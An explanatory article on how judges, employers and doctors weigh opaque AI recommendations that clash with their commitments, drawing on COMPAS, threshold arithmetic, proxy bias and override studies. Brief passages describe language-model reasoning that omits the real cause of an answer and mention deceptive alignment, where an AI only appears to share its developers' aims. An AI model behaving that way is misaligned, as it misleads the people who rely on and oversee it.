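# How decision-makers evaluate opaque AI recommendations that conflict with their stated commitments

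## What is an opaque recommendation, and how can it conflict with a commitment?

An opaque recommendation is advice whose actual grounds the recipient cannot inspect. Courts, hospitals, employers and public agencies now get such advice from software, including estimates of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, rankings of job applicants and suggested treatments. In most of these settings a person, the decision-maker, still makes the final choice and answers for it. The defendant, applicant or patient is the decision subject. A stated commitment is a value, rule or policy that the decision-maker or their organisation has declared they will act on. Sometimes the advice conflicts with that commitment.

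In an invented example, a judge at bail hearings decides whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. She has publicly committed to detaining defendants under 21 only when the danger is clear. A 19-year-old comes before her, charged with assault after a fight. He has one earlier arrest and no convictions. The county's risk tool has processed his file, and its output is the single word "detain". The judge sees no clear danger in what she has read herself.

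Her promise allows her to detain young defendants, but it sets a higher decision threshold for them. She would need a higher predicted probability of harm to detain a 19-year-old than a 40-year-old man. She cannot tell from the screen whether this defendant is above that threshold, because the same one-word output could be based on something in the record that makes the danger clear, in which case detaining him would keep the promise, or be based merely on his age, in which case detaining him would break it.

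### Where the opacity comes from

In *Authenticity in algorithm-aided decision-making*, the philosopher Karlan lists several obstacles to understanding the grounds for a recommendation. Companies keep their methods secret, some models are too large for even their engineers to follow, and many systems give a recommendation without explaining it. Language models add another obstacle because they can give explanations that read well but may be untrue. It is useful to distinguish these obstacles because they have different remedies.

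The standard example of secrecy is COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate the risk that a defendant will commit further crimes. Its maker, Northpointe (now Equivant), treats how it weights the factors as a trade secret. Eric Loomis, a defendant in Wisconsin, objected that a court had used a score he could not check when sentencing him. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin upheld the sentence in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), but agreed that he could not see how the program calculated the score, although he could verify the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal history.

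A secret tool may still be simple. Stevenson and Slobogin (2018), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments and the Double-Edged Sword of Youth*, used the COMPAS scores of 4,020 defendants in Broward County, Florida, to find which facts about a person predicted the score. Age and the number of prior arrests alone accounted for 68% of the variation in the tool's violence score. The other 32% remains unexplained, but the result suggests that a judge might well be able to follow the calculation if the company published it.

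Publication would not help much with other systems. *Young and Dangerous*, a comment in the Michigan Law Review on how risk tools treat youth, explains that in machine learning the programmer picks the training data, the factors and the outcome to predict, and the algorithm works out how heavily each factor counts and how the factors interact. A large neural network, the kind of model inside a language-model assistant, can have billions of parameters learned this way. A judge could have a full copy of such a model and still not know why it recommended detention.

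An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. One example is Virginia's Nonviolent Offender Risk Assessment, a checklist for drug and property offenders. Anyone with the form can work out the score by hand, by adding up points for factors such as the type of offence, sex, age at the time of the offence and prior felony convictions. The assessment recommends an alternative to prison only for offenders who score 38 points or fewer.

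Even a simple model can produce an opaque recommendation in court if the interface leaves out how the model reached it. *Young and Dangerous* reports that when tools sort people into low, medium and high risk, judges typically receive only the category, not the factors or the arithmetic. COMPAS reports appear slightly more detailed, with scores from one to ten for pretrial, general and violent recidivism risk. But these scores are ranks, not probabilities, so a one means only that the defendant is in the lowest tenth of scores. This kind of opacity is the easiest to fix because the missing figures already exist and only need to be included in the report.

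Suppose the county replaces its tool with a language-model assistant that writes several paragraphs of reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its verdict. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that this text alone does not adequately explain the verdict. They call an explanation faithful when it includes every factor that causally affected the output and correctly describes how those factors combined. It need not describe each internal computation, but the answer must depend on the written steps, and no critical cause may be missing. The researchers would also like the reasoning to be sound by ordinary standards, though they concede that a faithful account of bad reasoning will look bad.

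Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12 cm, whose perimeter is 30 cm. If a false statement that the three sides add up to 32 is inserted into the question, a model may work through the correct steps for the third side, then answer 32 without mentioning the statement that determined its answer. They warn that in medicine, a model's written reasoning could justify a recommendation while omitting that the model relied on a spurious correlation. In law, it could hide a bias from the training data behind a plausible argument. The reasoning can leave out such influences without containing anything false. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes reasoning that gives a wrong cause from reasoning that only leaves out an important part of the decision.

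In the bail case, the assistant might write that the charge is violent and that the defendant has been arrested before. Both statements are true, but if his age tipped the recommendation, the judge now has a mistaken belief about why the assistant made it. With the one-word tool, she at least knew that she had no reasons.

Such text often serves as a post-hoc explanation, an account of an opaque model's output that the model itself or another method produces afterward. Post-hoc explanations can be faithful, but fluency isn't evidence that they are, so confirming that a particular explanation is faithful requires separate evidence.

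### What the judge and the tool may disagree about

The simplest conflict is over facts. The tool predicts that the 19-year-old will hurt someone if he goes home, and the judge does not expect him to. This disagreement does not challenge her promise, which permits detention if the prediction rests on good evidence of a clear danger. She therefore needs to see that evidence.

A judge and a bail tool can seem to contradict each other, though, because the judge is considering danger while the tool predicts arrests. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a bail tool whose developers publish its factors, includes a score for violence, and *How the PSA Works* defines the outcome as an arrest for a violent offence during pretrial release. Some violence never leads to an arrest, and the police sometimes arrest people who did nothing.

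A conflict over means goes deeper because it challenges the reason for the commitment. Suppose the judge made her promise because she believes that jail turns young people who would have settled down into repeat offenders. This belief has some support. In the Loomis case, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin cited an American Bar Association warning that placing low-risk offenders among higher-risk ones may increase reoffending. But a tool's developers could in principle have found that 19-year-olds with this sort of record, once released, are soon charged with a more serious crime and spend years in prison. The recommendation would then count against the promise, because her leniency would be sending the people she meant to spare to prison.

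A "detain" recommendation can be evidence that a judge's policy backfires only if the tool compares what happens after detention with what happens after release. An ordinary risk score estimates only how a defendant will fare if released, so a judge who takes its "detain" as such evidence is misreading the score.

The last possibility is a conflict over values, where the tool serves a different aim from the judge's. Northpointe designed COMPAS to help a corrections department place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. The presentence report in Loomis's case carried a warning that the scores were not intended to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. Sentencing has several purposes, as the court noted, and only some of them concern reoffending.

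Youth is where these purposes pull hardest against each other. It lowers blame and raises risk, which is why Stevenson and Slobogin call it a double-edged sword. A tool that only predicts crime will count youth against a defendant, a judge who cares about desert will count it in his favour, and neither has made a mistake about him. (Their argument is mainly about sentencing. A bail judge is not yet punishing anyone, so her leniency needs some other ground, perhaps the damage that a few weeks in jail does to a first job. The clash has the same shape.)

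Values also enter later, when a score is turned into a recommendation. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* explains that a jurisdiction may create release recommendations that attach conditions to particular scores. When a tool gives a recommendation rather than a number, then, local officials have already decided how much risk is too much. A judge who treats "detain" as only a prediction may be deferring to someone else's policy choice, which her own promise was supposed to replace.

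### Who made the commitment, and why

Some commitments are personal values. Karlan borrows the philosopher David Brink's definition of authenticity as acting on ideals that one reflectively and sincerely accepts at the time. Decisions that go against such ideals are inauthentic, even if they turn out well by other measures. People can revise their personal values without asking anyone.

Professional duties are different, because the holder did not write them and cannot drop them. A doctor has to respect a patient's wishes even when she thinks they are unwise. Judges also inherit duties. *Young and Dangerous* argues that American criminal justice has a centuries-old commitment to leniency towards the young, and that risk tools which treat youth as an aggravating factor contradict it. If that is right, the bail judge had some obligation to young defendants before she promised anything.

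Organisational policies bind people who may have had no say in them. In *When Talk and Walk Diverge*, Ghasemaghaei (2026) studies a hiring scenario in which a firm's stated policy, the "Talk", conflicts with its AI system's recommendation, the "Walk". The policy prioritises performance in some versions of the scenario and inclusion in others. An employee facing this conflict reports to an employer that issued the policy, installed the system, and could change either.

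Other people rely on a public promise. Voters may have supported the judge because of what she said about defendants under 21, and defence lawyers may advise their clients based on it. She can withdraw the promise, but it would be odd to do so halfway through a hearing because of one word on a screen. Her commitment is probably several of these kinds at once, since she believes in it, her profession tends to agree, and she stated it publicly.

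### Visible and hidden conflict

In the bail case as described so far, the judge can see the conflict because she knows the recommendation ("detain"), the defendant's age and her own promise. The conflict is also visible in Ghasemaghaei's hiring scenario.

A conflict can be hidden. If the tool's output were instead "high risk of violence", the judge, with no reason to doubt it, would conclude that the danger is clear, detain him, and believe she had kept her word. But if the score were high mainly because he is 19, she would have used his youth as the proof of danger that her promise required before she would jail someone so young. Following the recommendation would breach her commitment, and nothing in the output would show it. Karlan's hiring cases, in which a manager committed to fairness relies on a résumé filter, have the same structure.

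Something close to this could happen with COMPAS. In the Broward County data, Stevenson and Slobogin found that age alone explained 57% of the variation in the violence score, while current charge and criminal history together explained about 20%. On average, eighteen-year-olds scored twice as high as forty-year-olds. Some of age's apparent effect may come from things that go with age, such as unemployment. Stevenson and Slobogin reply that this makes little practical difference, since young people get higher scores either way. They also worry that the label "high risk" suggests bad character, so a judge who does not know that youth produced it may blame a defendant for being young.

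A conflict can stay hidden even when a tool's scoring factors are public. The PSA's published factors for its violence score include a current violent offence and, separately, a current violent offence by someone aged 20 or younger. The assault charge in the bail case would therefore add to the defendant's score twice, once because it is violent and again because he is under 21, the group the judge promised to protect. She could find this out in a few minutes. But if she never looks, or if the county's form shows her only the total, the conflict is as hidden from her as it would be if the factors were a trade secret.

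Karlan argues that a conflict counts even if the decision-maker could not have known about it. In his example, a doctor with a deep commitment to her patients' wishes has to treat an unconscious woman whose family she cannot reach. A program that predicts patients' preferences favours aggressive treatment, so the doctor goes ahead, but the woman wakes and tells her that she would have refused. Karlan thinks the doctor is blameless but could reasonably regret that her action conflicted with her commitment. On a purely subjective view, all that matters is that she did as well as she could given what she believed. Karlan's point seems to apply to public promises too. Voters who learned that the judge had been jailing teenagers because of their age might excuse her for not knowing, but they would hardly say that she had kept her word.

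### Following too much and too little

An override is a final decision that departs from the recommendation. Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right advice. Automation bias, a common source of overreliance, is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves and to stop looking for evidence against it. *Young and Dangerous* explains that courts are prone to something similar because sentencing requires judges to balance considerations that nobody can measure, and a risk score looks objective and precise by comparison.

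These terms work best for conflicts over facts, where events can in principle show who was right, and poorly for conflicts over values. The tool may be correct that a 19-year-old is more likely than a 40-year-old to be arrested again. The judge who follows it may still break her promise, even though a tally of accurate predictions would count her decision as a success.

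## What does a disagreement between the system and the decision-maker show?

A recommendation to detain combines a predicted probability of harm with a decision threshold. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) describes AI advice in general as the product of a model that turns data into a probability and a separate rule that turns the probability into advice. A judge can therefore reject the advice and still accept the prediction.

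### Where the threshold comes from

The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Let D be the cost of detaining someone who would have done no harm, and H the cost of releasing someone who goes on to do harm. If the probability of harm is p, detaining has an expected cost of (1 − p) × D, because it is a mistake only when the defendant is harmless. Releasing has an expected cost of p × H. Detention is the less costly choice when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × D, which rearranges to:

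p > D / (D + H)

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) derives the same formula for a judge choosing between jail and release. Only the relative harm of the two possible errors matters, so someone has to say how many wrongful detentions are as bad as one wrongful release, but nobody has to put a price on a week in jail.

Suppose the county improves the bail judge's screen so that it shows a 35% probability of harm next to the word "detain". The officials who configured the tool considered a wrongful release four times as bad as a wrongful detention. With D = 1 and H = 4, their threshold is 1/5, or 20%, so the tool recommends detention at a 35% risk. The judge's promise to defendants under 21 contained no number, but suppose it amounts to treating the two mistakes as equally bad. Her threshold is then 1/2, and she would release the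 defendant. She accepts the tool's prediction but disagrees with the officials about how to weigh the two mistakes.

More evidence about the defendant would resolve the disagreement only if it moved the probability to 20% or below, or above 50%, where both thresholds lead to the same decision. Because the thresholds agree in those cases, a long run of agreement between the judge and the tool does not show that the county shares her values.

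Thresholds can be far lower than users expect. In an example from Autor and colleagues, missing a case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The formula then gives a threshold of 1%, so a doctor who reads an alert as "this patient probably has pneumonia" has misunderstood it.

Developers can also build the weights into the model by penalising some errors more heavily during training. This inflates the model's scores. If a bail tool's training counted each missed harm four times, a perfectly fitted model would give a defendant whose true risk was 35% a score of about 68% (1.4 divided by 2.05). A judge who took that score for a probability and applied her 50% threshold would detain him, unknowingly breaking her promise because his true risk was below the threshold.

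There may be little to gain from training a model with weights that reflect a value judgment. Autor and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays and on a standard set of everyday images. In both, training without the weights and applying them afterwards gave better results, even when the researchers used the weights to score the results. For pneumonia, this held at every stage of training and in every run. Their explanation is that a model already pushed towards one answer gains less from learning to tell cases apart. These findings weaken the case for building a value judgment into a prediction, though two applications don't establish a general rule.

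A recommendation can also shift the judge's own threshold. In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a judge fears an extra penalty, perhaps from an audit, if she releases someone against the tool's advice and he then does harm. The model adds this penalty to H. If it is as large as H itself, the judge who weighed both mistakes equally now has a threshold of 1/3, so she jails the 35% defendant. The visible disagreement disappears, although her view of him and her promise haven't changed. This result is theoretical and doesn't show how often real judges behave this way.

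An observer who sees only the final decisions will struggle to tell whether a decision-maker weighs outcomes differently from the system or predicts them less accurately. In *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, Ribers and Ullrich (2020) model antibiotic prescribing by doctors who can differ in both respects. A doctor who prescribes against an algorithm's advice may be bad at recognising bacterial infections or may worry more about leaving one untreated, and a single prescription is consistent with either explanation.

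### When the dispute is about the facts

Suppose the judge disputes the prediction. For simplicity, let the tool and the judge each answer yes or no to whether a defendant would do harm, with the tool right 90% of the time and the judge right 80%. If their errors are independent, only the tool is right in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and only the judge is right in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. They disagree in 26% of cases, and the tool is right in 0.18/0.26, or 69%, of those.

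That favours the tool, but by less than "90% accurate" suggests. This also depends on the tool being as accurate for this defendant as it is on average. If it is right only 75% of the time for teenagers with short records, for example, while the judge stays at 80%, the chance that the tool is right when they disagree falls to 0.15/0.35, or 43%, and the judge is more likely to be right.

Such reversals are plausible. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), committees of three people answered 62.5% of items correctly and an AI model answered 65.3%, but their strengths differed by topic. The people were relatively often right where the model was wrong on items about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only appears to share its developers' aims, while the model was often right where the people were wrong on bias and fairness. Overall accuracy would have been a poor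 guide to either topic. A decision-maker needs an estimate of accuracy for the kind of case in front of her, which has to come from records of past cases.

Independence is a strong assumption too. If the tool learned from earlier judges' decisions, or if it and the judge both rely on the same misleading police report, they will tend to make the same mistakes. Keeping the accuracies at 90% and 80%, the results change as follows:

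| Cases in which both are wrong | Cases in which they disagree | Tool right when they disagree | Both right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (independent errors) | 26% | 69% | 97% |
| 6% | 18% | 78% | 93% |
| 10% (every tool error shared) | 10% | 100% | 89% |

Shared errors make disagreement rarer, strengthen the case for whichever party is more accurate, and make agreement less reassuring. The middle row's error correlation of about 0.33 is realistic. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* reports 0.41 between people and models. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested people and four AI models on synthetic legal evidence, the correlation between people and any single model was 0.26 to 0.34.

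Different AI models share more errors. The correlations between models were 0.60 in the AI safety study and 0.66 to 0.84 in the legal one. A judge who doubts her tool and consults a second AI system may therefore learn less than she expects. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on each of 98.4% of the questions.

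AI advisers can all agree and still be wrong, especially when their errors are correlated. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of advisers who were each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 members of a panel would be wrong about 5 times in 100 million. When the factors behind their errors had a correlation of 0.5, all 14 were wrong about 1.5 times in 100.

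### What only the person knows

When a judge and a tool disagree, each often has evidence that the other lacks. The tool can draw on thousands of past cases, while the judge hears the defendant answer questions. The calculations so far assume that one of them is right and the other wrong, but the sensible response is to combine their evidence.

Suppose the judge learns at the hearing that the 19-year-old has moved in with an aunt in another town, away from the man he fought. If such a move is a third as common among defendants who go on to do harm as among otherwise similar defendants who don't, the odds of harm fall from 35:65 to 35:195, a probability of about 15%. That is low enough for release even under the county's threshold. If she released him, she would be overriding the tool without rejecting either its prediction or the county's values, because the tool's data didn't include the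 move.

Some evidence suggests that professionals use information an algorithm lacks. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) studied advisers at Georgia State University whose software flagged students at risk of falling behind. The researchers compared students who looked alike in the data available to an algorithm and tested whether the advisers' choice of help was still related to the students' later results. They estimate that about two in three interventions were plausibly "expertly targeted" by this test, and the advisers' notes mention money troubles and personal circumstances that administrative records would miss. But passing the test is necessary, not sufficient, for expertise, and the researchers prove that observational data alone cannot establish that an intervention was expertly targeted.

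A decision-maker's own information helps only if the system doesn't already have it. Suppose the judge sees that the defendant has one earlier arrest. If she raises her estimate of the danger because of it, and the tool's 35% already includes it, she has counted the arrest twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models this mistake, known as correlation neglect. The more a person's information overlaps with the system's, the less the advice adds, and the more harm it does to treat the two as separate. The judge has to know what went into the score to avoid the error.

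### Outcomes that nobody counted

A tally of who was right can also mislead because it counts too few outcomes. Suppose a judge must detain one of two defendants. One has a 30% risk of arrest if released and is the only carer of two small children. The other has a 25% risk and no dependants. A tool that minimises arrests would detain the parent. The judge detains the other defendant, and repeating this decision in similar cases leads to one extra arrest for every 20 choices. A tally of arrests would favour the tool, but it omits the effect on the children. Whether the judge made a mistake depends on whether keeping the children out of care was worth the extra arrests.

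An algorithm can seem to outperform judges because the comparison scores both on the single outcome the algorithm predicts, while the judges pursue several. Kleinberg and colleagues call this omitted-payoff bias in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which compares bail judges with an algorithm. Researchers can address it by also scoring the same decisions on the other outcomes. If the algorithm still does better on violent crime, for example, a special concern about violence cannot explain why the judges departed from it.

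Another gap in bail data is that they show what released defendants did but not what detained defendants would have done if released. If a judge jails someone the tool recommended releasing, no later event will show whether the judge or the tool was right.

Aims the system leaves out do not justify every override. A judge can always claim afterwards that she had another aim, and pursuing it may be improper where the law allows her to consider only certain risks. Some overrides are also simply prediction errors. The economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes about which defendants will commit misconduct, according to Courthouse News.

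### When the target stands in for something else

A system can also predict the wrong thing accurately. The outcome people care about often isn't in the data, so developers train the model to predict a proxy, a stand-in that someone has measured and recorded. Their choice of proxy can settle a question of values before any decision-maker sees a score.

The best-known case comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for a programme offering extra nursing and appointments. The algorithm's stated purpose was to find people with complex health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year.

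The score predicted cost well for both Black and white patients, and those with the same score went on to have roughly the same costs. But the Black patients were sicker. At the score where the hospital automatically identified patients for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, against 3.8 for white patients. The health system spent about $1,801 less a year on a Black patient than on a white patient with the same number of conditions, so an accurate forecast of spending understated Black patients' needs. The researchers calculated that closing the gap in health would have raised the Black share of those automatically identified from 17.7% to 46.5%.

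The software's recommendations therefore conflicted with a hospital's commitment to help its sickest patients, but the conflict was hidden. The algorithm did not use race as an input, and checking its predictions against actual costs would have revealed little error. The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected little of the problem. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if they had chosen at random among patients with similar scores.

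Obermeyer and colleagues accept that cost was a reasonable target to predict, since the programme existed partly to save money. But saving money and treating the sickest are different aims, and they lead to different choices of patients. When the researchers trained one model to predict cost and another to predict chronic conditions, the highest-risk group was 14.1% Black under the first and 26.7% under the second. The group chosen for illness also accounted for a smaller share of all costs, 12.1% instead of 16.5%. Someone has to decide which aim matters more, and here the developer did so by choosing what to predict.

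The bias was largely fixable once someone had identified it. According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients and worked with the researchers on a new target. HealthExec reported that a target combining health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. Noticing this kind of bias is harder than fixing it. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that it is also harder to detect than other kinds. The usual test compares predictions with the recorded outcome, which in these cases is the source of the bias.

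Bail tools have a similar weakness, because they use arrests as a proxy for crimes. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) shows that giving such a tool more information can make it worse. Suppose police patrol one neighbourhood so heavily that its residents are arrested more often than similar people elsewhere, although they commit slightly fewer crimes. Adding the neighbourhood to the model would worsen its forecasts of crime but improve its forecasts of arrests, so the judge would see its measured accuracy rise.

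### Working out which conflict it is

The bail judge can narrow down the source of a disagreement by asking the following questions.

| Question | What the answer tells her | Can she find out if the system is opaque? |
|---|---|---|
| What outcome does the system predict? | Whether it measures what she cares about, or a proxy that serves another aim | Yes, if the developer discloses the target |
| What is the predicted probability, and what threshold did officials set? | Whether the advice reflects high risk or a low tolerance for risk | Yes, if the county discloses both and the score is a true probability |
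| Would she still disagree if she accepted the prediction? | If so, values divide them; if not, the dispute is about facts | Yes, once she has the probability |
| Which of them is more accurate in cases like this one? | Whom to believe about the facts | Partly, from past cases with known outcomes |
| Does she know something that the system did not use? | Whether to adjust the prediction | Partly, from a list of the inputs |
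| What produced this defendant's score? | Whether following the advice would break her promise | No, unless she can trace the calculation |

Disclosure can answer most of these questions without anyone examining the model's internals, but it can't answer the last one, whether the score is high because the defendant is 19. Her promise depends on that answer, because a score that is high due to his age is not the evidence of clear danger she promised to require. A list of inputs that omits age would not rule this out, because a model can infer a defendant's age from other facts, such as how long ago he was first arrested.

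## What do professionals do when a recommendation contradicts them?

The bail judge has to rule on the 19-year-old's case even if she can't answer all of these questions. Studies of people in similar positions draw on court records and experiments with invented cases. Few record what the decision-maker had promised beforehand, so researchers usually have to infer a commitment from a pattern of decisions.

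### When the advice breaks the employer's policy

Ghasemaghaei's hiring study comes closest to the judge's situation, because its participants knew the firm's stated policy. The 349 employees read a scenario in which an AI system's hiring recommendation either matched or contradicted that policy.

A mismatch made employees feel more strongly that the organisation had gone back on what it led them to expect (psychological contract breach). That feeling lowered their confidence that the AI operates by principles they accept (integrity-based trust), and they relied less on its recommendation. None of these steps concerns accuracy, so an employee could believe that the system picks people who do the job well and still reject its advice because it ignores what the firm promised. Better accuracy figures would probably not change that employee's mind.

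Employees who already saw the AI as less opaque were more likely to rely on it if they trusted it, but they also reacted more negatively when they felt a breach. Perhaps people who think they understand a system see a broken policy as somebody's choice, while others can suppose there was a good reason they cannot see. If so, opacity would soften the reaction even to advice that breaks the policy for no good reason.

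In a follow-up analysis, value-laden policy messages also intensified the backlash when the AI contradicted them. A firm that presents its hiring policy as a moral commitment may therefore lose more trust than one that promises only to hire the best performers.

The hiring decisions were hypothetical, and ignoring the software posed no risk to participants' careers, so the study cannot show how much employees would resist the software's advice at work. Their lower reliance also should not be called underreliance, because employees who set aside advice that contradicts the firm's policy may be following that policy.

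### Judges who go easier on the young

Real judges in Virginia have faced a conflict like the bail judge's. In the early 2000s, the state's courts began using the checklist that recommends an alternative to prison for nonviolent offenders with low scores, but judges still made the final decision. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) compared sentencing before and after the change. According to The Washington Informer, the data covered tens of thousands of felony convictions from 2000 to 2004.

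Offenders just below and just above the cut-off score are nearly alike, so a jump in sentences at that point shows the effect of the recommendation. Those who scored just low enough for the tool to recommend an alternative to incarceration were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those just above the cut-off, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges diverted fewer than half of the people for whom the tool recommended an alternative.

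Overall, the checklist shifted jail and prison time from low scorers to high scorers without changing the total. If it had helped judges pick out the right people, reoffending should have fallen, but Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence that it did. They tested whether prison was making high-risk offenders worse, and found that incarceration reduced reoffending for up to seven years. The predictions were weak. Even a model the researchers built under ideal conditions explained less than 3% of the variation in reoffending, although it still sorted many defendants by risk. Part of the explanation for the lack of a clear fall in reoffending was also that judges were lenient with young defendants, who tended to have high scores.

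After the tool was introduced, defendants under 23 became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated relative to older defendants, and their sentences grew 12% longer. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53%. Judges' leniency prevented nearly three-quarters of the rise in incarceration that full compliance would have caused, but even judges who mostly held to the older practice shifted somewhat toward the recommendations.

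These overrides look more like traditional leniency toward young defendants than poor prediction, because random mistakes would not track age so closely. In the journal version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) describe the overrides as "suggestive of alternative objectives". They estimate that strict adherence to the recommendations would have reduced the total number of people incarcerated but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

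A consistent pattern in someone's decisions can reveal their aim without showing that the aim is justified. The researchers found no evidence that the tool affected racial disparities statewide. But in the courts where it appeared most influential, the gap between Black and white defendants widened, partly because judges were more likely to be lenient to white defendants with high scores than to Black defendants with the same scores.

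### Whether overrides improve the outcome

*Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city rejected 12% of an algorithmic tool's recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of its recommendations to detain high-risk ones. The judges had information that the tool did not use, including details of the current charges and defendants' mental health.

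Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested whether these overrides helped, which required estimating how detained defendants would have behaved if released. By their estimates, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most did about as well as if they had overridden the same number of recommendations at random. The remaining 10% outperformed the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

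The defence that the judges were pursuing a different aim is weaker here than in Virginia, because bail law allows judges to consider a defendant's characteristics only if they bear on the risk of misconduct before trial. A higher tolerance for risk doesn't explain the result well either. Judges who tolerated more risk but could rank defendants accurately would release the least risky of those the tool recommended detaining, and so would do better than choosing among them at random.

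Judges who release the youngest defendants may appear to predict risk poorly, because younger defendants tend to be higher risk. Stevenson and Doleac expect reluctance to jail young people to affect bail decisions too, even where prevention is supposedly the only ground for detention. They argue that earlier research may therefore have overestimated how often judges make prediction errors. Some of the overrides that look random in the mid-Atlantic city could be deliberate leniency. If so, the problem would be disobedience to the law as much as poor judgement.

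Discretion looks more useful in the college advising study by Schechtman and colleagues. Five specially trained advisers held 5,269 meetings with the programme's 520 students, about ten per student. Advisers logged which of 20 kinds of help they gave, and five kinds met the researchers' test for using information that an algorithm lacked. After four years, the students' grade averages were 0.16 points higher than a control group's, and they had earned about six more credits.

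That improvement came from the whole programme, which included software alerts and regular reviews of degree plans. Georgia State was the only one of eleven institutions in the trial to show significant gains. The software's old risk predictions were unavailable, so the study has no count of how often advisers overrode them. The study is stronger evidence that advisers add information than that they are right to reject advice. Advisers also had far more opportunity to learn about a student than a judge has to learn about a defendant in a hearing that lasts a few minutes.

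### Following advice only when it fits

The public-administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc use the term "selective adherence" for officials' tendency to follow algorithmic advice when it suits their prior beliefs and set it aside when it doesn't. Schechtman and colleagues cite a laboratory study by Green and Chen in which people followed risk scores selectively, often amplifying existing biases.

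Judges who always did this would decide every case as they would have without the tool, but they could cite its score whenever it supported their decision. Doing it only some of the time can do more damage. Suppose a tool recommends detaining 30 of every 100 defendants from each of two neighbourhoods. A judge accepts all 30 recommendations for the neighbourhood she distrusts and only 15 for the other. She has jailed twice as many people from the first, although the tool recommended detaining equal numbers. An auditor who examined only the detentions would find that the tool had recommended every one.

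The leniency that some Virginia judges showed to white defendants with high scores fits this pattern but doesn't prove it, because two defendants with the same score can differ in ways the checklist leaves out. To tell selective adherence from good use of extra information, a researcher would have to look at the recommendations a judge accepted as well as those she rejected, and check whether her reasons for rejecting them would apply equally regardless of the defendant's race.

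### Doctors who trust a wrong label

Doctors tend to expect that they would not defer to an AI recommendation they disagreed with. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In*, a review of research on doctors' attitudes to AI, identified 18 studies in which between 64% and 86% of physicians and trainees said that a doctor who disagreed with an AI recommendation would rely on their own judgement or ask a senior colleague. In *German medical students´ views regarding artificial intelligence in medicine*, 82.5% of 833 students agreed that the physician's judgement should prevail even over a well-tested and accurate algorithm, while 8.4% agreed that the algorithm's should.

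In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) studied what doctors did when an AI system was wrong and they had the evidence to find out. They ran two experiments with physicians recruited online (105 and 118 after exclusions). Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI system had labelled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new treatment and half "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the treatment and then immediately learned whether the patient recovered.

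The labels had no bearing on recovery. In the first experiment, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated patients recovered. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the treatment, so the treatment had no effect. The physicians then rated how effective the treatment was for each group, from 0 to 100.

| Experiment | AI label | Patients treated | Average rating | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
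| 1: treatment works equally well for all | Highly sensitive | 89% | 69.5 | 50 |
| 1: treatment works equally well for all | Lowly sensitive | 56% | 51.0 | 50 |
| 2: treatment does nothing | Highly sensitive | 78% | 67.6 | 0 |
| 2: treatment does nothing | Lowly sensitive | 37% | 47.2 | 0 |

The physicians made the wrong labels look right by treating "highly sensitive" patients more often. At the treatment rates in the first experiment, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, against about 14 of the others. A physician who only counted recoveries would conclude that the labels were correct, but the difference came entirely from the treatment rates. The correct comparison was between treated and untreated patients with the same label.

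That comparison was hard to make in the second experiment because physicians left, on average, only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated. They would also have seen about 16 patients in that group take the treatment and recover. For patients with the other label, physicians who gave more doses tended to rate the useless treatment more highly.

In the first experiment, physicians rated the AI system's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but neither their ratings nor their general attitude to AI predicted how much the labels affected their choice of whom to treat. It also may not have mattered much that the labels came from an AI, since Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of internet users, whose instructions did not present the classification as AI-based.

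The physicians in the experiments had no patient histories, no medical knowledge of the disease, and no information about whether the AI had been validated. Vinas and colleagues accept that deferring to the system may have been a reasonable response to such uncertainty. But they argue that the physicians should still have taken the recovery rates as a warning, at least by the time they rated the treatment. This argument is stronger for the ratings than for the early treatment decisions, which physicians made before seeing many outcomes.

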